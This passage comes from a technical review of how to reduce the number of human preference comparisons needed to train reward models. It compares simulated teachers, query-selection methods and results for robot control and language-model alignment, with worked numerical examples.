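For the short-sighted teacher, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight. The threshold for skips and ties is a tenth of what an average clip currently earns. An agent with an average return of 600 over 1,000 steps earns about 30 in a 50-step clip, so its threshold is 3. For an agent with a return of 20, the threshold is 0.1. The tie-calling teacher therefore states a preference based on tiny differences between walkers that can barely move, but calls a tie on larger differences between competent walkers. A person would probably find the barely moving walkers harder to compare.

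Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and tie-calling teachers, but often did poorly with the mistaken and random ones. On four-legged walking, skips and ties were more useful than perfect answers. This may be partly because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model to score them further apart, while a tie trains it to score them closer together.

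Lee and colleagues also tried to protect against wrong answers by lowering the reward model's target probability from 1 to 0.95. This helped only marginally on two-legged walking with 500 answers from the mistaken teacher. STAR uses the same target when its margin setting is 0.05, where it helped with a perfect teacher and very few answers. The lower target seems to limit overfitting more than it protects against a person's mistakes, though Lee and colleagues report their test on only one task.

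They also compared rules for choosing clips on the four-legged task. Disagreement and entropy sampling both did better than random choice. Coverage sampling, which spreads the questions over as many kinds of clips as possible, did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the tie-calling teacher and 2,000 questions, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns. Close pairs can evidently be worth asking about, at least when the teacher reliably recognises a tie, though a person might guess instead.

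Later researchers have reused these simulated teachers. *RIME* (2024), a method designed to cope with wrong answers, uses B-Pref's definitions of the perfect, tie-calling and mistaken teachers, with the same threshold. This makes results easier to compare, but tests of a method's tolerance of human error often rely on the same few guesses about how people err.

### What wrong answers cost

If the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry, in bits, is

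$$1-H(e)=1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Dividing the 26.6 bits needed to fix four weights to within a hundredth of their range by this limit gives the number of answers, which rises steeply as errors become more common:

| Wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for four weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 37 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 96 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 224 |

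These are lower limits, and a program has to handle errors well to come near them. If the teacher errs on 10% of questions, a program that treats every answer as certain would get 27 correct answers in a row only 6% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would use 81 answers, and all 27 majorities would still be right only 46% of the time. Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights, as the linear methods from Sadigh's group do, is better because later answers can correct earlier ones.

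No such formula gives the number of extra answers a deep reward model needs to make up for errors, because nobody knows how many bits of information the model needs. A flexible network may also learn the errors. If 10% of 100 answers are wrong, the network can fit those ten as closely as the other 90. Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments give a rough idea of the loss with real people, whose answers were at worst about half as efficient as perfect simulated ones.

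### Why informative questions can be hard

The mistaken teacher errs on 10% of all pairs, however obvious the answer. The random teacher errs 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. People probably also err more often on close pairs. If so, a rule that favours close pairs would raise the error rate, but an experiment with the perfect or mistaken teacher wouldn't show this.

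Suppose the reward model gives the first clip in a pair an 80% chance of being better, and the difference is clear enough that a person answers correctly 98% of the time. Her answer provides 0.60 bits of information on average. For another pair, the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance, but the clips look so alike that she answers incorrectly 30% of the time. Her answer to this pair provides only 0.12 bits on average, although entropy sampling would choose it over the first.

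The way a simulated teacher answers can change how methods compare. On movement tasks, *PB²* outperformed QPA only when the teacher answered at random on similar clips. Methods that give the reward model better features or reuse old practice don't deliberately choose harder questions, so their savings seem more likely to hold with people, though wrong answers could still harm them.

*Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and colleagues, proposed an information-gain rule that accounts for this by subtracting the person's expected uncertainty from the program's. In simulations of four tasks, each with 100 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the rule led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal and slightly fewer than random questions. The improvement was largest in the early questions.

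Bıyık and colleagues also let the simulated people answer "about equal". Their model includes a smallest noticeable difference δ, and the chance of picking the first trajectory is

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The formula for the chance of picking the second trajectory is the same with the two rewards swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, two equally good trajectories get "about equal" 46% of the time, and each gets picked 27% of the time. If the first trajectory's reward is higher by 3, the person picks it 88% of the time, says "about equal" 10% of the time, and picks the wrong one 2% of the time. Adding the "about equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

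Real people also found the information-gain questions easier than the volume-removal ones. But the researchers had first asked each participant to rank the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Someone teaching a robot for the first time may not have thought as carefully about what she wants, so her answers could be less consistent.

### Neither too similar nor too different

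Very different options can also be hard to compare. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people lose a common basis for comparison when two items differ too much. They represent a person's ideal as a point *w* in a space of possible items and assume that she prefers whichever item is closer to it. For items *p* and *q*, let $B=\lVert w-p\rVert^2$ and $A=\lVert w-q\rVert^2$ be the squared distances from her ideal. In their "confidence-aware" response model, she prefers *p* with probability

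$$P(p\succ q)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{A-B}{\sigma_0\sqrt{A^2+B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the logistic function and $\sigma_0$ sets how noisy her answers are. The square root makes her less certain when the items are far from what she wants.

For example, suppose someone's ideal speed is 16 km/h, a robot estimates it at 15, and $\sigma_0$ is 0.5. If the robot asks her to choose between 14.9 and 15.1, she gives the right answer 63% of the time. She is right 88% of the time with 14 and 16, but only 63% with 5 and 25. In an ordinary model with constant noise, the last pair would be the easiest.

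Their method, Info-Synth, constructs the pair that should be most informative under this model. It centres the pair on the current estimate of the person's ideal and separates the two items along the direction where that estimate is least certain. Each item's distance from the centre is roughly the square root of the total remaining variance, so the items move closer together as the robot learns.

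The response model doesn't capture the problem this creates. Its formula depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so it treats a choice between speeds of 15.999 and 16.001 as no harder than one between 15 and 17, provided the person's ideal lies in the same relative position. A real person would see no difference between 15.999 and 16.001. Combining the formula with the smallest noticeable difference from Bıyık and colleagues could prevent such questions.

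Nadagouda and colleagues tested Info-Synth in three ways:

- With artificial users in four dimensions, it estimated their ideals more accurately than random questions or an older method for constructing pairs. The lead over the older method was clear at a noise level of 0.1 but very small at 0.001. The researchers acknowledge that the older method wasn't designed for their response model.
- With recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts, a variant restricted to existing pairs predicted preferences about as well as a search through all the pairs, but took much less computing time per question. The choices came from three real people, who had answered 1,874, 1,010 and 837 questions.
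- When tuning three settings of a simulated wheeled robot, it followed paths more accurately than random questions and at least as accurately as a search through a fixed set of candidates.

The robot test can't show whether very different options confuse people, because the program that gave the answers became more reliable as the difference grew. The recorded choices came from people, but that test compared ways of selecting questions, not models of how people answer. An ideal distance is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. None of them trained a deep reward model and a policy together.

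### People in recent deep experiments

In 2025, Bai and colleagues used STAR to teach four movements from people's answers. A simulated walker learned to march with a lowered body, a cheetah learned to prowl and to jump high, and a hopper learned to do a backflip. Each movement took 50 answers, which would take about three to four minutes at the pace of Christiano's contractors. They show the results on video but give no scores and no comparison with another method.

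Lee and colleagues had also taught a backflip with 50 answers in *PEBBLE*, four years earlier. The backflip is the only movement that people taught with both methods, and it shows no saving for STAR over PEBBLE. The comparison is rough, and STAR might still have needed fewer than 50 answers or produced a better backflip.

STAR's tests on recorded behaviour used human answers and did include scores. Where STAR beat the next best preference method, its lead was much smaller than the 34.8% it reached in the online tests with a perfect teacher. People's mistakes may explain some of the difference, but the competing methods and the tasks also changed. The maze results are particularly uncertain because STAR's average lead was only 3 points, while its scores on individual mazes had standard deviations of 10 to 17 points.

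| Recorded tasks, human answers | Ordinary reward model | Next best or best rival | STAR | Best method with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 20 | 56 | 59 | 59 |
| Four movement tasks | 62 | 89 | 92 | 90 |
| Four robot-arm tasks | 73 | 79 | 77 | 79 |

All the preference methods in the table learned from the same set of human answers, so the larger gap between STAR and the ordinary reward model is encouraging evidence that better learning algorithms can help with real answers too. But a fixed set of answers can't show whether choosing better questions helps.

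The 2026 studies of R4 and DROPJ also involved people, but neither measured how many ordinary comparisons its method would replace. The 2023 test of QPA came closer because it compared two methods using the same number of human answers, but only two people took part.

### When fewer questions take longer

A method can ask for fewer comparisons and still take more of a person's time. If the clear pair from the earlier example, which provides 0.60 bits, takes four seconds to judge, collecting 26.6 bits from similar pairs takes 44 answers and about three minutes. If people could get close pairs right 98% of the time by studying each for 15 seconds, each answer would provide 0.86 bits. Then 31 answers would be enough, but they would take nearly eight minutes.

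Longer clips involve the same trade-off. If judging a whole trajectory takes 30 to 50 seconds, each judgment has to replace about ten comparisons of short clips to save time. Whole trajectories may be worth the extra time when short clips leave out what matters, as perhaps happened in Q\*bert, but not when a walker repeats the same step throughout. Skipped pairs also take time, because the person has to watch both clips before deciding to skip.

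The stopping rule in *Asking Easy Questions* can account for answering time, but the designer has to decide how many seconds a bit of information is worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues instead used a penalty that was lower for pairs differing mainly in one feature, since people may find those easier to interpret. A deep reward model would need another way to recognise such pairs, because it isn't given named features.

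People also spend time waiting for questions. If a program takes 45 seconds to produce a question that a person answers in five, cutting the wait to five seconds reduces the total time by 80%, while halving the number of questions reduces it by 50%. Info-Synth selects questions faster, so it could save a person time even when it needs as many answers as a slower method.

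## Is the problem the same for language models?

Researchers who train language models also want to ask people fewer questions, but they often start from tens of thousands of comparisons, not hundreds. Choosing comparisons carefully has cut the number needed by between a third and five sixths, depending on the test. The largest cut came from an experiment in which another language model gave all the answers. None of the selection experiments below fitted a reward model to one person's preferences using only a few dozen comparisons, which would be the closest equivalent to someone teaching her own robot.

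### What changes when the behaviour is text

A person comparing text reads a prompt and two replies, then picks the better one. The reward model scores each reply and predicts the choice with the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for clips.

The reward model usually starts from a network already trained on large amounts of text. This network turns a prompt and a reply into an embedding, which serves as a list of ready-made features. The reward model then mainly has to learn from the comparisons which of these features people like, whereas the Atari reward model also had to learn the features themselves.

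Varied questions are also easier to produce. A language model can write several different replies to any prompt, which takes computing time but no practice.

One set of human comparisons can serve many users. If a million people use a model trained on 60,000 comparisons, there is about one comparison for every 17 users. Collecting fewer comparisons mainly saves the developer money, especially where only doctors or other experts can judge the replies.

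*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses three public collections that show the current scale of preference data. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, Skywork has 80,000 and Tulu 3 has 272,000. These figures don't measure human work, though. A language model judged the replies in UltraFeedback. If a person took 30 seconds to read and compare two replies, 60,000 comparisons would take 500 hours.

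### Experimental design on the last layer

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements that determine a set of weights as precisely as possible. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues applied this theory to trajectories with known features. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply it to a neural reward model by treating everything before the last layer as fixed while they choose the questions. The reward is then a weighted sum,

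$$r(x,y)=w\cdot\Phi(x,y)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, Φ is the list of features that enters the last layer, and *w* holds that layer's weights. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a batch of answers would determine *w*:

$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^{\top}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first reply in pair *i*. D-optimal design picks the batch that maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

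Suppose there are two features and the program can ask two questions. The replies in each pair differ by 2 units in one feature only, and the predicted chance of either being preferred is 0.5, so each question contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1. If both pairs differ in the first feature, the determinant is (1 + 1) × 0 = 0. If each pair differs in a different feature, the determinant is 1 × 1 = 1, so the rule favours varied questions. If the second answer were already 99% predictable, that question would contribute only 0.04, reducing the determinant to 0.04.

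The rule also avoids pairs that are too similar, and two identical replies contribute nothing. If a feature has a weight of 1, pairs that differ by 1, 2 and 4 units in it contribute 0.20, 0.42 and 0.28.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long. The program instead treats all the candidate pairs as if they had been labeled, calculates how much the determinant depends on each one, and keeps the pairs with the largest effect. A second version adds the information from earlier answers, so that a new batch doesn't repeat that information.

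Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on replies from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models gave the answers in place of people. After each batch, they retrained a small network on the embeddings, which took only a few minutes even with 10,000 answers. The two D-optimal methods ranked replies more accurately than the others, which included entropy sampling and a batch form of information gain. Their results also varied less between runs, and they did better at picking the best of 500 replies. Shen and colleagues plot these gains but don't report what percentage of answers they save.

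Smaller batches worked better for the D-optimal methods because the reward model could learn from each batch before the program chose the next. Comparing replies to different prompts also usually improved efficiency, especially for entropy sampling. This second finding may not hold with people, because a reward model scores every reply on one scale, while a person may have no clear basis for deciding whether a good recipe is better than a good apology.

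### Why uncertainty alone produced repetitive questions

Gleave and Irving found that none of their selection rules clearly beat random choice on summaries of Reddit posts. Melo, Tigas and colleagues give two explanations in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). The first is that estimates of a large network's uncertainty are biased. The second is that rules designed to choose one question at a time pick redundant questions when used to choose a whole batch.

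For example, suppose the reward model is least certain about posts on family arguments. The 100 highest-scoring pairs might all come from such posts. The first ten answers could remove most of that uncertainty, but the program has already selected the other 90 pairs. This redundancy may matter less in Gleave and Irving's experiment, where the program chose from only 16 random pairs at a time.

The method of Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

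$$\text{score}=\hat U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,\hat H(X\cup\{x\})$$

The first term is information gain, which the program estimates from several small networks that share one frozen language model. The second is the entropy of the prompts chosen so far, *X*, together with the new prompt *x*. The program estimates this entropy from distances between embeddings, much as PEBBLE estimates how widely an agent has explored. After choosing each pair, the program updates the second term but not the first, so it can build a varied batch without retraining.

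Melo and colleagues used stored human answers to 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and the program saw each answer only after choosing its question. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer answers than random choice to predict preferences equally well, and 68% fewer when the researchers tested the same reward models on summaries of news articles, which they hadn't trained on. Choosing questions by information gain alone didn't reduce the number of answers needed on the Reddit test, though it helped somewhat on the news articles.

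The prompts each method chose support the redundancy explanation. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical information-gain batch were distinct, while for most of training nearly all the prompts in BAL-PM's batches were. Using a larger language model didn't remove the problem. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved 31% to 33% of the comparisons on Reddit, and information gain alone still saved none.

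This is the best evidence in this area that selection can reduce the number of human answers needed, because it comes from choices real people made, including their mistakes. But the experiments measured only how well the reward model predicted those choices, not whether a language model trained with it would write better summaries.

### Near-ties or clear differences?

In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object that D-optimal design wastes questions on preferences that are already settled. Suppose the estimated difference in reward between two replies is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so that preference is settled. The second range includes zero, so either reply could be better.

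Their simpler method picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z)-|\hat\theta\cdot z|$$

where *z* is the difference between the replies' features, $\hat\theta$ holds the estimated weights, and *D* is the margin of error. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the program asks about the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large in a constructed case with *d* pairs, each depending on its own separate weight. All the preferences are clear except one, where the rewards differ by only ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a method that uses only the margin of error needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers, while theirs needs $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, their method needs 200 answers instead of 10,000. The advantage should be smaller for real replies, which share features, so an answer about one pair also helps with others.

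They tested the method on three stored datasets. People supplied the preferences in Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless replies, while language models supplied those in UltraFeedback and Nectar. The baselines were random choice, picking the pair closest to a tie, D-optimal design, and two other methods that use the margin of error. Averaged over 50 runs, the new method predicted preferences most accurately on the Anthropic and UltraFeedback data. On Nectar it led early, but picking the pair closest to a tie eventually did about as well. D-optimal design started well on the Anthropic data but then improved little. The paper doesn't state how many answers the method saved.

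Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also favour near-ties and report a much larger saving. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to rank 100 items, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. But the items were random numbers, and a formula gave the answers. Since 100 items make only 4,950 pairs, the random method compared each pair more than three times on average. A reward model for text can apply what it learns to replies that nobody has compared, so this result is weak evidence of how many comparisons such a model would save.

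Melikidze and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about near-ties. They mostly trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats a reply's reward as

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

plus a term that cancels when both replies answer the same prompt. Here π is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of the other. The difference in reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, so the predicted preference for the first is 53%. Fitting an answer makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. If both replies are good, this teaches the model very little about what to avoid.

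Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models reply to each prompt, and used a group of small networks to estimate a range for each reply's reward. Suppose three of the ranges are 6–8, 5–9 and 1–3. An established method called double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random value from each range and picks the reply with the highest value, then repeats this to find a second reply. It would compare the first two replies. Melikidze and colleagues propose two alternatives: DRTS, which picks the reply with the lowest value in the second draw, and DeltaUCB, which picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow. Both would compare one of the first two replies with the third.

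The table shows improvements over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks, including math and instruction following. Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise any difference below 0.008 for fine-tuning or 0.02 for reward models.

| How the program chose each pair | Replies judged per prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
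| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two promising replies (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Probable best and worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older uncertainty-based methods. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset. This saved a third of the pairs, about the same as BAL-PM did on Reddit. Random choice worked better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, but only with large datasets.

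The last row of the table changes what the sixfold saving means. DeltaQwen pairs replies from a large and a small model of the same family and treats the large model's reply as better, without anyone judging either. It still had the highest average for fine-tuning, mostly because of one benchmark. Much of the improvement on these benchmarks must therefore come from contrasting strong and weak replies, not from learning what a particular person likes. A reward model trained on the same pairs performed poorly.

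No person judged the replies in these experiments either. A language model with 235 billion parameters scored each one for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. To make the comparisons easier to run, the researchers had it score every reply in advance, about 1.8 million for UltraFeedback. The experiments therefore reduced the number of judgments used for training, but not the amount of computing.

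Zhao and Jun aim to predict every preference correctly, so the last preferences to be learned are those between nearly equal options. A language model may write well without getting these right, and Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the model trained with it. People would also probably judge clearly different options faster and with fewer mistakes.

### Lessons for robots and games

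Asking about current behaviour seems useful in both settings. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) have the latest version of the language model write new replies before each round of questions. They argue that a model can't learn to write better replies if all the comparisons are between old ones. QPA draws its clips from an agent's latest runs for a similar reason.

ActiveDPO also uses the language model in training to choose the questions. It calculates how much each reply's reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, and selects pairs whose sensitivities differ in ways that earlier questions haven't covered. Each reply has one sensitivity per weight, so the program compresses the list, for example to 8,192 numbers. Lin and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing ones on several models and datasets. They also argue that different models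 need different questions. If so, a dataset chosen to suit one model may be less efficient for another.

Variety within a batch should help with clips too, since two clips of nearly the same stumble provide little more information than one. But B-Pref's test of coverage sampling suggested that variety isn't enough by itself. BAL-PM combines variety with uncertainty, and in tests both contributed to its results.

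Last-layer design is harder to transfer to robots because it depends on informative embeddings, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A robot's reward model usually starts from random weights, so its last-layer features carry little information during the first questions, which matter most. Lindner and colleagues' last-layer method had mixed results with such networks. A pretrained vision model might supply better features.

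### Fitting one person's preferences

In a dataset that serves many users, differences in taste count as noise. According to Melo and colleagues, two people judging the same replies typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. If every disagreement came from independent slips, each person would be wrong 15% to 28% of the time, and an answer would carry at most 0.15 to 0.40 bits. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste, such as one person liking short replies and another liking detail. A personal reward model has to learn those differences, and a single person's answers may be more consistent than a group's.

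The experiments above don't show how many answers that would take. Nadagouda and colleagues used recorded choices from three individual people, but each had answered more than 800 questions. BAL-PM pooled its annotators' choices, and the other studies used pooled datasets, reward models or formulas.

Suppose a developer builds a personal model for each person by keeping the shared features fixed and fitting only a last layer with 512 weights. By a rough estimate from the counting argument for linear rewards, determining every weight to within a tenth of its range would take about 1,700 perfect answers. If people's tastes differed in only eight main ways, and the developer already knew them, about 27 perfect answers would be enough, or about 50 if the person erred 10% of the time.

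Those eight directions would have to come from many other people's answers, much as Hejna and Sadigh's reward model learned from earlier tasks. Like that reward model, the personal model would then be weak on unusual requests, such as one for replies that differ from the usual ones in a way the eight directions don't cover.
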